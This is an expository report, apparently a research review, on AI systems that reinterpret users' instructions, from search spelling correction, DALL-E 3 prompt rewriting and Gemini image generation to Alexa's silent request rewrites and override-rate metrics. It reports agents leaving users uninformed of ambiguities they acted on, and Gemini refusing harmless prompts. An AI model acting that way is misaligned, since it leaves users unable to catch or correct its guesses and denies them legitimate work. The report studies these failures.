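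People may also find it hard to state their threshold. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer's work in 1975. For one common form of tuberculosis, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) found calculated thresholds of around 2–3%. When researchers asked clinicians directly, most said they would not treat below 20–50%.

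One explanation is that the clinicians gave more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by the disease. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% they gave by intuition. Similarly, a mistake that an assistant introduces by changing users' instructions may bother them more than an equally harmful mistake of their own that it fails to correct. If so, a designer who counts only lost time and money will set the threshold too low.

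### Wrong probabilities

The thresholds assume that the system's confidence is calibrated. Suppose it is 96% sure of its guesses but right only 80% of the time. With L = 4 and no chance to undo the action, the system acts because 0.96 is above the threshold of 0.95. But at 80% accuracy the gains and losses cancel out, so acting is worth 0 on average, while asking is worth 0.6.

Disclosure also protects users from this kind of mistake, so a system with unreliable confidence figures has another reason to tell them what it has assumed. If users catch and undo 90% of wrong actions, acting is worth about 0.67 even at the true rate of 80%, slightly more than asking.

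Long tasks make calibration harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

Small risks also add up. An agent that makes ten independent guesses, each with a 95% chance of being right, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. In practice the errors aren't independent, since an early misunderstanding can affect everything after it. A confidence threshold that is sensible for a single guess may therefore be too low for each guess in a chain.

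### Actions with no undo

Disclosure helps only when r is small, so it does little good after an assistant has wrongly sent a confidential draft to CNN. If the loss is 100, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be impossible or prohibitively expensive.

Many actions that seem reversible can be undone only under certain conditions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for fully restoring what an agent has changed. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent message doesn't fully undo sending it if somebody has already read it, because the third requirement isn't met.

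A mistake can also become harder to undo while the user remains unaware of it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another person then added to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. A more careful method kept the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but couldn't resolve overlapping changes automatically. Telling the user promptly about a guess therefore makes them more likely to spot a mistake and gives them time to fix it while that is still easy.

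Even people who study reversibility can disagree about it. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, with 115 in the least reversible class. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, agreed with about half, and judged nearly all the other tools to be less reversible than their draft ratings indicated. An assistant that relies on a list like this could easily assume an action can be undone when it can't.

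Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a rule that needs no exact utilities. Every request rests on certain claims. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", for example, assumes that there is only one such reservation. An agent may act only if, for each claim, it has seen that the claim is true, the user has settled the matter when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while they can still undo the action. The first condition adds looking things up, an option that Horvitz's model lacks. An agent can often do this, it may require nothing from the user, and the agent needs to ask only when looking can't settle the question.

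The third condition requires that the action can be undone and that the user is told about it, but agents don't reliably tell the user. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 AI agents a tool that could restore whatever they changed, agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. But when a search returned one matching record and indicated that there was a second, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the second in no more than half of those runs. The tool made mistakes easier to fix, but users who weren't told had to find out about a mistake some other way before they could fix it.

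## Experiments comparing hidden, visible and editable rewriting

The calculations above treat disclosure as both telling users about a guess and letting them undo it. *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (Koenemann, 1996) separated the two in an experiment where 64 complete novices searched 75,000 Wall Street Journal articles with a system that could add words to their queries.

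The system chose the words through relevance feedback, in which the user marks some results as relevant and the system adds important words from those articles to the query. This form of query rewriting uses better evidence than popularity, because the user has pointed to examples of what they want.

Each person did two 20-minute tasks. Everyone used a basic version without relevance feedback for one of them. For the other, three groups used versions that differed only in how they handled the added words, and a control group did without feedback again. The textbook account by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto (1999), in *Modern Information Retrieval*, gives the average number of rounds, or passes through the cycle of changing the query and looking at the results:

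| Version | Could users see the added words? | Could users change them? | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | No words added | No words added | 8.2 |
| Hidden | No | No | 7.7 |
| Visible | Yes | No | 8.8 |
| Editable | Yes | Yes | 5.8 |

For example, someone looking for articles about bank failures might mark one about a Texas bank as relevant, and the system might then add "Texas" and "oil" to the query. With the hidden version, articles about oil companies start to appear and the person doesn't know why. With the visible version, they can see that "oil" is the cause but can't remove it. With the editable version, they can delete the word.

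### Seeing the words was not enough

The editable group needed 25% fewer rounds than the hidden group and 34% fewer than the visible group. The visible group, who could see the added words but not change them, needed more rounds than any other group, including those who had no feedback.

The difference of one round between the hidden and visible versions doesn't show that visibility does harm. If the groups were of equal size, each had only 16 people, so the difference could easily be chance. But there is no sign that seeing the words saved any rounds. Perhaps people could see from the list that something was wrong but couldn't fix it, so they kept trying other things. The list may also have given them ideas for further searches, which would be a better reason to continue.

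The visible version does not meet this report's definition of disclosed reinterpretation because it gives users no way to return to their original instruction. It is like a search page that displays "Showing results for CNN" without a link to results for "CCN".

The results for search quality are less clear. The measure was precision, the share of relevant results among the first 5, 10, 30 and 100 articles. People did much better with relevance feedback than without it. The editable group did significantly better than the control group, and the other two fell in between. This ranking suggests that user control helps, but the editable version's advantage over the hidden one could be due to chance. Koenemann concluded that the data suggest user control benefits both search performance and satisfaction. In the initial analysis, more control made searching more efficient, while effectiveness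 stayed the same or rose. Koenemann's adviser, Belkin, later wrote more firmly in *Interface Techniques for Making Searching for Information More Effective* that control over the added words led to better results and greater satisfaction.

Search times were similar in all four groups, so fewer rounds did not save time. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, a round took almost three and a half minutes with the editable version and a little over two with the visible one. People apparently spent the extra time choosing words. Reducing the number of rounds is not much of a gain in an ordinary web search, where it is easy to run another. It would matter more if each round cost money or had effects outside the computer.

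Participants didn't seem to mind having to choose words. According to *Modern Information Retrieval*, all of them preferred relevance feedback to the basic version, and several liked the "lazy" approach of picking from suggested words instead of thinking up their own.

### The case for leaving it to the system

Most other studies were less encouraging. Belkin acknowledges that users tended not to use relevance feedback when a system offered it, and weren't very pleased with the results when they did. Google had a similar experience with its "Did you mean" link before 2009.

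White and Marchionini, in *Examining the Effectiveness of Real-Time Query Expansion*, suggest two reasons why search systems seldom let users choose which words to add to a query. The choice doesn't fit into what people already do when they search, such as looking down a list of results. It may also come too late, since people need the most help while writing the first query. Similarly, Koenemann found in a separate study that ten experienced searchers mostly turned to relevance feedback only after trying several rewordings of their own.

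In later studies, Belkin's group compared two systems that suggested words to add to a search. One asked people to mark relevant articles first, while the other assumed the top results were relevant. The second took less work, and people accepted it more readily, were more satisfied, and got better results. They still decided which words to add.

Kelly and Fu (2006), in *Elicitation of Term Relevance Feedback*, examined whether people choose search words well by comparing the choices of 61 students with words that a system added automatically. Each student read descriptions of ten search topics, such as black bear attacks or drugs for mental illness, and wrote a short query for each. One group then ticked words on a list of 20 suggestions. A second group saw the same list with a sentence showing each word in use. The third saw only the sentences and typed any words they liked into a box.

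The automatic method assumed that the first ten articles a query found were relevant and added their 20 top-ranked words to the query. Kelly and Fu then ran all the queries on a collection of news stories that assessors had already judged for relevance to each topic.

The researchers measured precision among the first ten results, which is roughly what most people look at. They also used R-precision, which sets the cutoff at the number of relevant articles that exist. For a topic with 50 relevant articles, it is the share of the first 50 results that are relevant, so it is more sensitive to articles that a search misses.

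| How students added words | First 10 results: students' words | First 10 results: automatic | R-precision: students' words | R-precision: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked words on a list | 43.1% | 42.5% | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| Ticked words shown in sentences | 42.8% | 42.3% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Typed words after reading sentences | 44.8% | 42.4% | 23.6% | 25.7% |

Both methods clearly improved on the students' first queries, which scored about 33% on the first measure and 20% on the second. The students' words did slightly better in the first ten results, and the system's words did better on R-precision in two of the three groups. None of the differences between the students and the system was statistically significant.

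Equal results favour automation, because the students did work that the system could have spared them. The group with the text box added about 17 words to each query and scored at best a couple of percentage points higher. Kelly and Fu doubt that gains of this size would make a real difference to users.

Other researchers have been more critical of people's choices. Kelly and Fu describe a simulation by Ian Ruthven in which users were less likely than systems to pick words that improved a search, and were unlikely to choose the suggestions that could have helped most. Anick found that people searching the web used suggested words, but their results did not improve. By contrast, Efthimiadis studied a system in everyday use and found that people took about a third of the suggestions and generally benefited.

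The results of these comparisons can depend on how success is measured. In *Query exhaustivity, relevance feedback and search success*, Vakkari, Jones and colleagues (2004) found that searches did better when users took part in expanding the query, if all relevant items were counted. The advantage disappeared when they counted only the items that users recognised as relevant. They attributed the advantage to a lenient standard of relevance, which gave no extra credit for highly relevant documents.

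These studies are weaker evidence about inferred intent than they look. Kelly and Fu's students were working on somebody else's topics, so they had no private goal for the system to misinterpret. They rated their familiarity with the topics at less than 2 out of 7, and they never ran a search or saw its results. The experiment tested whether the students or the system were better at finding words that occur in relevant articles, and the system had the advantage of access to the whole collection.

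Automatic rewriting could make results worse for someone who types "CCN" and wants CCN. If the first ten results are about CNN, the system will treat them as relevant, add words such as "news" and "broadcast", and move the search further from what the person wanted. Automatic rewriting is therefore most useful when the system has the user's goal right and the difficulty is in the wording.

A system can also avoid much of the guessing by asking users for more detail. Belkin's group compared a search page that asked people to describe their information problem with one that asked them to enter a query. The first page led to much longer queries, higher satisfaction and fewer rounds of searching. Users supplied the missing detail themselves, so the system had less to infer and they had fewer of its guesses to override.

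### Silent rewriting of image prompts

Image generators leave more room for rewriting than search engines do, because a short request for a picture leaves most of the picture's contents to be filled in. In late 2023, when other software sent a request to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 through its API, the language model GPT-4 rewrote the request by default, typically adding detail. DALL-E 3 then worked from the new version.

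Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested how prompt rewriting affected people who wanted one particular picture in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and recruited 2,059 people in the United States in December 2023. Each person received one of 15 target images at random, such as a photograph of a masked woman holding a basket of groceries, and tried to reproduce it by writing prompts.

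Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. The target stayed on the screen beside their earlier prompts and images. The system kept no memory between attempts, and the researchers told participants this. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best image was among the 20% closest to the target earned another $8. The researchers excluded some people, mainly for making too few attempts or repeatedly using the same prompt, which left 1,893.

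The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three systems: the older DALL-E 2, which used prompts as written; DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting; or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to GPT-4 not to change the prompt. They used the hidden instruction because OpenAI provided no setting to turn rewriting off. None of the participants knew that a system might change their prompts.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures with similar content into similar lists of numbers. A second measure, closer to human judgements of likeness, gave consistent results.

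With rewriting mostly suppressed, people using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2. With the usual rewriting, they scored only 0.0069 higher. Silent rewriting therefore erased 58% of the newer model's advantage:

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 ≈ 58%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 76%, so the loss was probably substantial, though its exact size is uncertain. But DALL-E 3's full advantage was fairly small, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting reduced it by about 0.11.

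### Why silent rewriting makes learning harder

About half of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 came from people changing how they wrote prompts. When Jahani and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2, with rewriting mostly suppressed, similarity rose by 0.0084. The remaining 0.0079 or so came from the different prompts people wrote after seeing what DALL-E 3 could do. Those prompts were 24% longer on average, and people more often refined an earlier attempt instead of starting again. These longer prompts brought no detectable gain when the researchers gave them to DALL-E 2.

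People whose prompts were silently rewritten gained 0.0069, slightly less than the older prompts gained on DALL-E 3 without adaptation. Rewriting therefore lost users about as much as they could have gained by learning to use the new model.

GPT-4's rewriting may have done this both by making good prompts worse and by keeping people from learning to write them. Jahani and colleagues have direct evidence for the first explanation, because they read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. The second explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it. Jahani and colleagues could have tested whether the rewriting group had also learned less by running that group's original prompts through the version of DALL-E 3 without rewriting, but they didn't.

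This is to be expected because trial and error depends on connecting a change in the words to a change in the picture. Someone might ask for "a woman holding a red shopping basket" and then add "wearing black gloves". If the system uses the words as typed, most of the change in the picture comes from the gloves or from chance. If GPT-4 rewrites each prompt from scratch, it may put the first woman in a supermarket and the second at a street market. The person sees the background change and may conclude that mentioning gloves was a mistake.

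Inconsistent rewriting can quickly obscure the lesson, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that mentioning the gloves improves the match by 1 point on average, and that each picture's score also varies by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A person who compares one picture from before the change with one from after it will see an improvement about 64% of the time. If inconsistent rewriting doubles the standard deviation to 4 points, that falls to 57%, not much better than a coin toss. The person would then need four times as many pictures to learn the lesson as reliably, and most people who expected to succeed within ten attempts won't make 40.

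A better rewriter would do less damage to each prompt, but it could still make learning harder if it filled gaps in the request differently each time, even when every version was a reasonable reading.

### How far the image result extends

The task put automatic rewriting at an unusual disadvantage. Participants were trying to match a specific image that GPT-4 couldn't see, and its additions were meant to improve images in general. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot, with nothing particular in mind, may welcome the extra detail. Jahani and colleagues make the same distinction and don't conclude that automatic rewriting is always harmful. Their result applies best to people who know what they want, such as a designer trying to match an existing style.

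Despite the hidden instruction, GPT-4 changed 59% of the comparison group's prompts. On a scale where 100 means unchanged wording, the group's prompts averaged 77, against 44 with the usual rewriting. The experiment therefore compares less rewriting with more. If rewriting hurt the comparison group too, the 58% figure understates the full harm.

All the models date from 2023. The 58% figure comes from one combination of GPT-4 and DALL-E 3, and a newer combination could do much better or have less need to rewrite. Better models are less likely to solve the problem of a rewriter that doesn't know the user's goal, because only the user has the missing information.

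Nobody in the experiment saw a rewritten prompt, so we can't tell from it whether disclosure would have helped. Disclosure would have been easy, because OpenAI's API returned the revised text to the researchers' software, which stored it, and any developer who received that text could have shown it under the picture. Koenemann's results give reason to doubt that showing the text would be enough. A person who reads "in a busy supermarket" under their picture also needs to be able to delete it. They could type "no supermarket" in the next prompt, but the rewriter could change that prompt too.

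### When Gemini's additions contradicted the request

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app generated pictures that conflicted with users' requests. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) described outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google, which had launched the feature three weeks earlier, stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

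Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, which it treated as sensitive.

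"Tuning" could mean training the model differently or changing the instructions around it, and Raghavan doesn't mention rewriting users' prompts. The case is therefore evidence about what happens when a system's additions override a request, by whatever mechanism, but not evidence that silent prompt rewriting caused the failure.

Gemini's additions also differ from a spelling correction in their purpose. A search engine's change from "CCN" to "CNN" is a guess at what one person wanted. Showing a range of people is partly such a guess and partly a policy about what pictures should look like across all users. The policy does little harm when a request, such as one for a picture of a football player, doesn't specify who to show, because the picture has to show somebody.

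Raghavan gives "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as examples of requests that specify ethnicity. For these, Gemini should simply have followed the words. The historical pictures are harder because a request for a Viking doesn't mention ethnicity. A system that adds details only where the user has said nothing could still get the picture wrong, so it also has to recognise what the word "Viking" implies.

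Users caught these errors because the pictures were so strange. If Gemini had changed something less noticeable, such as a teacher's age, many people would probably have taken it for an ordinary choice by the image generator. Google responded by turning off all pictures of people, which also took the feature away from users whose requests it had been handling correctly. If Gemini had listed what it added and let people remove it, someone who wanted a historically accurate Viking could have corrected that one picture. The refusals would have needed a different fix, because there was no picture to correct.

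## What override rates measure and what they miss

Most wrong guesses are less obvious than Gemini's, so companies look for them in what users do next. One common measure is the override rate, the share of reinterpretations that users visibly reject. It is easy to collect because most systems already log clicks and deletions. But a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the guesses are good, because users may not notice the bad ones or may not bother to object.

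### Which acts count as overrides

In search, the clearest signal of an override is a click on the link back to the original query. Google labels this link "Search instead for", and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Testing Revert In Place Of Search Instead For* (2024) showed a test of the word "revert". The Russian search engine Yandex tells users to click "Cancel" under the search bar (*My query is corrected automatically*). Microsoft calls Bing's version a recourse link.

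Other signals are harder to interpret, because people do the same things for other reasons:

| System | Possible override | Another reason for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that corrects queries | Clicking back to the original query | Curiosity about what changed |
| Phone keyboard | Deleting or undoing a corrected word | Deciding on a different word |
| Voice assistant | Saying "stop", or rephrasing the request | No longer wanting the thing |
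| Image generator | Rewriting the prompt | Wanting a second picture |
| Coding agent | Interrupting it, or undoing its changes | Remembering another requirement |

Rephrasing is a useful but noisy sign of an error. Wilbur, Kim and Xie (2006), in *Spelling Correction in the PubMed Search Engine*, searched the logs of PubMed, the US government's search engine for medical research, for pairs of similar words that came from the same internet address within 300 seconds. When one word was missing from PubMed's database, it was much more likely to come first than second, as one would expect if people were fixing mistakes. Sometimes the correct word came first, probably because people retyped a query and made a slip the second time.

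Many people whose search fails don't rephrase it. In *Searchers Seeking*, Renaud (2014) asked 48 people to find news about topics such as Scottish independence without using the most obvious words. A minority kept trying new terms, but most stayed with their first query and paged through the results. An engine that relied on rephrasing to detect failures would have missed much of their frustration.

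### What companies have published

Google, Microsoft and Yandex appear to have published no figures for how often people click back to their original query. The nearest figures are for PubMed's spelling suggestions, which users clicked 36% of the time when the feature was new, 40% after about six months and 45% after about a year. Wilbur and colleagues don't say whether the rate rose because the suggestions got better or because people came to trust them more.

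The suggestions were much better than the click rate implies. Two judges, working together, rated 96 of 110 (87%) as good. If the same share was good when users were clicking 45% of suggestions, only about 13 of every 100 were bad, but users ignored 55. Counting every ignored suggestion as a mistake would overstate the error rate about fourfold.

In 2021, Microsoft extended Bing's spelling correction to more than 100 languages. Microsoft's *Speller100* reports that clicks on spelling suggestions rose "from single digits to 67%" in live tests, and that people reworded queries by hand 5% less often. Microsoft doesn't break the results down by language. As at PubMed, the suggestions that people didn't click may well have been correct.

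The same guesses look better as automatic corrections than as suggestions, because a user who does nothing is counted as accepting a correction but rejecting a suggestion. Suppose half of all users never react to anything around the search box. Users will then click at most 50% of the suggestions and override at most 50% of the mistaken corrections.

For phone keyboards, Google has published changes in a related measure but apparently not its actual values. Sivek and Riley (2022), in *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*, tested a version of Google's keyboard that adapts to where each person tends to touch the keys. They tracked the Words Modified Ratio, the share of words that users change after entering them. The ratio leaves out mistakes that users miss or decide not to fix. It also includes changes of mind and typos that users correct themselves, so it is not a pure override rate.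 In British English, the ratio fell by 1.88% relative to the ordinary keyboard, which could mean a fall from 10% to about 9.8% or from 2% to about 1.96%.

*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) reports absolute figures from an experiment in which 150 people copied short phrases on their own Android phones, using a simulated autocorrection feature in place of the phone's own. Because the researchers knew what each person was supposed to type, they could count wrong corrections whether or not anyone objected.

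Of 1,238 autocorrections, 7% were wrong. People left 36% of the wrong ones in place, either because they didn't notice or because they didn't care. They undid 30% at once and fixed the other 34% in some other way, often after typing more text. The same errors therefore produce different override rates depending on what the researchers count:

| Measure | Share of all autocorrections |
|---|---|
| Wrong corrections | 7% |
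| Wrong corrections that people fixed in any way | 4.5% |
| Wrong corrections that people undid at once | 2.1% |

These shares are rough, since there were fewer than 90 wrong corrections. The participants also had the correct text in front of them. People writing their own messages have no correct text to check against, although they may care more about the result.

### From errors to overrides

The override rate is roughly the product of three things:

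override rate ≈ error rate × chance of noticing × chance of objecting

In Alharbi and colleagues' experiment, the error rate was 7% and the other two factors together came to 64%. The researchers couldn't separate those two factors because the text looks the same whether someone misses an error or ignores it.

Whether users notice a wrong correction depends on what they are looking at. *Proofread* (2024), a paper on a Gboard feature, mentions that fast typists like to watch only the keyboard, without checking the words they have entered. Sound can matter too. *Exploring the Impact of Word Prediction Assistive Features on Smartphone Keyboards* (2024) compared blind people's typing with and without word prediction. Their total error rates were similar, but they corrected more errors with prediction on, which the paper attributes to hearing the wrong word. Without prediction, they often missed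 a doubled letter or a deleted space. Many of these errors were probably the users' own slips, but a wrong autocorrection is just as easy to miss.

Whether people undo a wrong correction depends partly on how much effort it takes. In Alharbi and colleagues' experiment, fixing a wrong autocorrection took 5.5 seconds on average, which may seem too long to spend on a message to a friend. Android Authority reported that Gboard now highlights the words it has changed and lets users restore the original with a tap. That should make people more likely to notice and undo a bad correction. If so, Gboard's override rate will rise even though its corrections are no worse than before.

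The formula is only approximate, partly because people sometimes override correct reinterpretations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 reinterpretations, of which 10 are wrong, and users override three of those. If they also override two of the 990 correct ones, out of curiosity or by accident, then two of the five overrides don't reflect errors by the system. Such overrides make up a larger share of the total as the system improves.

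### When a few users suffer most of the errors

An overall override rate can also conceal large differences between users. In an invented example, 1,000 people each have 100 requests reinterpreted. The system is wrong 1% of the time for 980 of them and 40% of the time for the other 20, perhaps because their names or interests are unusual. Users override 30% of the wrong guesses and none of the correct ones.

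| | 980 users | 20 users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretations | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors | 980 | 800 | 1,780 |
| Overrides | 294 | 240 | 534 |
| Error rate | 1% | 40% | 1.8% |
| Override rate | 0.3% | 12% | 0.5% |

An overall override rate of about 0.5% looks excellent even though the small group, 2% of users, gets an error two times in five and receives about 45% of all errors. The overall rate would be the same if the system were wrong 1.78% of the time for everyone.

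The company could find the problem by calculating a separate override rate for each user, since users in the small group each override about 12 in 100 reinterpretations. This works only if the company can link each user's requests and has enough of them. With five reinterpretations per user, more than half of the small group would have no overrides.

The override rate can also fall because the system keeps guessing wrong for the small group. If people in that group come to expect bad guesses and override only one error in ten, they produce 80 overrides instead of 240, and the overall rate falls from 0.53% to 0.37%. If they stop using the system, the rate falls to 0.3%.

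### Why silent systems have the fewest overrides

Disclosure makes errors easier to notice, and a link back makes it easier to object. A silent system therefore has fewer overrides than a disclosed one of the same quality. These figures are also invented:

| | Error rate | Chance of noticing | Chance of objecting | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Silent | 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.1% |
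| Silent, with twice the errors | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |

The worst system in the table has less than a tenth as many overrides as the system that tells users when it reinterprets their instructions. If a company rewarded its engineers for a low override rate, they would have an incentive to remove that notice.

Companies can have other reasons for removing notices. In 2012, Bing dropped its recourse link in some cases and made it less prominent in others. In *To Err is Human*, Microsoft's Shum and Ramsey explained that the link could be superfluous or embarrassing. For example, users gained nothing from being told that Bing had expanded "define interesting" to include the word "definition". Bing kept the link where its change might not be what the user wanted. This policy is sensible if Bing's confidence is justified, but where the link is gone, clicks on it can no longer reveal Bing's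 mistakes. Bing's expansions could be wrong, as when it expanded "AMD", the name of a chip maker, to a form of macular degeneration, an eye disease.

Companies train their systems on overrides, so missing overrides can affect later guesses too. Microsoft explains that search engines have largely relied on feedback from recourse links to learn which spelling mistakes people make. Google's keyboard team has used corrections that people reverted as negative examples and suggestions that they picked as positive ones (Google Research's *The Machine Intelligence Behind Gboard*). A wrong correction that nobody reverts doesn't become a negative example. For less common languages, there may also be too little feedback to train on. For Speller100, Microsoft addressed this by adding artificial typos to ordinary web text, training the model to remove them, and training related languages together.

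### Checking guesses without waiting for objections

Alternatively, people can inspect a random sample of queries. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a ten-day test of a new spelling corrector on 4.2% of the traffic of a large Chinese-language search service in September 2025. Annotators found a misspelling rate of 0.86% with the new corrector and 2.58% with the old one, which was itself based on a language model. This method doesn't depend on users noticing anything. But a measure of misspellings may miss correct queries that the system wrongly changed, and an annotator who sees "CCN" can't tell what the user wanted.

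A company could also ask a random sample of users whether it had understood them. The sample would include people the override rate misses because they didn't object, although some would ignore the question and others would never learn that the guess was wrong.

In an experiment with Microsoft's spelling corrector, Li and colleagues randomised some of the corrections, because an ordinary log records how people responded to the corrections they received but not what they would have done with others.

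The corrector included the top-ranked version of each query and added each of the others with a probability that was tuned to fall between 10% and 90% and was higher for versions with better scores. The log recorded the system's choice, the probability of that choice, and a success score based on the user's clicks.

To estimate how a new policy would perform, the researchers kept only the page views where the random choice happened to match what that policy would have chosen. They then divided each page's score by the probability of that choice:

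estimated value = (1/N) × Σ (score / probability of the choice)

Here N is the total number of page views, and the sum covers only those that match. The division corrects for the experiment showing some choices more often than others.

Suppose a new policy would always add the second version of the query, and there are two kinds of query, in one of which that version is a much better guess. The numbers are invented:

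| | Second version is a good guess | Second version is a poor guess |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the experiment adds it | 80% | 10% |
| Page views with it | 800 | 100 |
| Successful searches among those | 560 | 20 |
| Estimated successes if every page had it | 560 / 0.8 = 700 | 20 / 0.1 = 200 |

A simple average of the matching page views gives a success rate of 580 out of 900, or 64%. That is too high, because the experiment added the second version mostly where it was a good guess. The reweighted estimate is 900 out of 2,000, or 45%.

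### How well the method worked

Li and colleagues checked the method against another policy they ran live during the same week. The reweighted estimates of their main measure closely matched the live results on each of the seven days, while the simple average was much further off. For the click-through rate, the difference between the estimate and the live result was not statistically significant. The method also accurately reproduced which positions on the page people clicked and how soon they clicked after searching.

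The researchers then used these estimates to choose the settings for the new model that beat the old corrector. When one user typed "catalina left attorney", the new model found the San Diego lawyer Catalina Leff, whereas the old corrector had searched for the word "left".

The method needs accurate records of the probabilities. If the log records 5% for a choice that had a 10% chance, each matching page counts twice as much as it should. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often each choice occurred with how often it should have, and such tests exposed faults in earlier versions of their data. Rare choices also make the estimates noisier, since a page with a 10% probability counts ten times.

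Randomisation makes the company much less dependent on overrides. If a bad correction makes people less likely to find something worth clicking, the scores fall even when nobody notices that the engine changed the query. The company can also compare many policies without trying each one on users.

But clicks still measure satisfaction only indirectly. Someone who wanted CCN may click on a page about CNN before realising the mistake, and someone who reads the answer on the results page may not click at all. Li and colleagues argue that clicks can nevertheless be better evidence than a judge's opinion. For "tom cruise", a judge would favour the actor's official website, but search logs suggest that people more often want news about him. Outsiders can't assess how well their own measure handles such cases, because Microsoft kept it confidential. Li and colleagues also rescaled the published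 figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The design also left out a comparison that matters for people with unusual requests. The engine always used the top-ranked version of a query, so the log contained no result pages without it. If the corrector ranked "CNN" first, the experiment couldn't show how people would have fared with results for "CCN" alone. It also didn't randomise whether users saw a notice, so it provides no evidence about the effects of disclosure. Finally, the estimate is an average, so 20 badly served users among 1,000 would have little effect on it. The company would need to examine those users separately to see the problem.

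Search engines can run such experiments because a slightly worse page of results usually does little harm. Li and colleagues also limited the randomness to protect users. Randomizing is much riskier for an assistant that sends messages. Choosing at random between CCN and CNN, for example, could send a confidential draft to the wrong recipient.

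## Voice assistants that rewrite requests without asking

A smart speaker often has no screen to show a correction notice, and a spoken notice takes up the user's time. By about the end of 2019, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was correcting millions of misheard or misspoken requests every week without telling users, according to Amazon's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects*.

Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe how the system worked. Alexa turned speech into text, and a rewriting engine checked the text before Alexa interpreted it. If the text was on a list of requests with known replacements, the engine passed on the replacement. The list covered several kinds of mistake:

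| Request as Alexa transcribed it | Replacement | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| play maj and dragons | play imagine dragons | Alexa misheard the band's name |
| don't ever play that song again | thumbs down this song | Alexa didn't understand the wording |
| play island ninety point five | play island ninety eight point five | The user got the name wrong |

Alexa's system used the same method to rewrite requests whether or not it had heard them correctly. A rewrite can restore the literal request after a mishearing, so that a person who said "imagine dragons" gets what they asked for, but it overrules what the user said if Alexa heard correctly.

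### Learning from rephrased requests

Amazon started with three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It split each customer's requests into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. If someone says "play maj and dragons", hears that Alexa can't find it, and then says "play imagine dragons", the session contains both the failed request and a likely correction.

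The system next converted each request into an interpretation, which recorded the subject, the action and any names. "Play Despicable Me" and "Put on Despicable Me" have the same interpretation, so the system could pool evidence from people who worded the same request differently.

A session counted as a failure if the user ended it by telling Alexa to stop, or gave up after Alexa couldn't do what they asked. All other sessions counted as successes.

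Finally, the system combined the sessions into an absorbing Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, including final states that the chain can't leave. The final states were success and failure, and the other states were interpretations.

Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate this with three sessions in which people tried to play the album "Despicable Me". Alexa misheard the name as "stickable me" and produced three wrong interpretations, here called A, B and C. The sessions give these probabilities:

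| Current interpretation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A | A again, B, C or failure, with a 25% chance of each |
| B | The correct album, every time |
| C | The correct album, every time |
| The correct album | Success, every time |

Nobody succeeded directly from A, so its own chance of success is 0. But half the time, the next step from A is to B or C, which both lead to the album. A quarter of the time, the person returns to A and has the same chances again. The probability of getting from A to the album is therefore

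1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2) + … = 2/3

The album always leads to success, so its score is also 2/3. This is higher than 0, so the system learns to replace A with the album. In general, an interpretation's score is the chance that a session starting from A ends successfully on that interpretation. If A had the highest score, the system would leave it unchanged.

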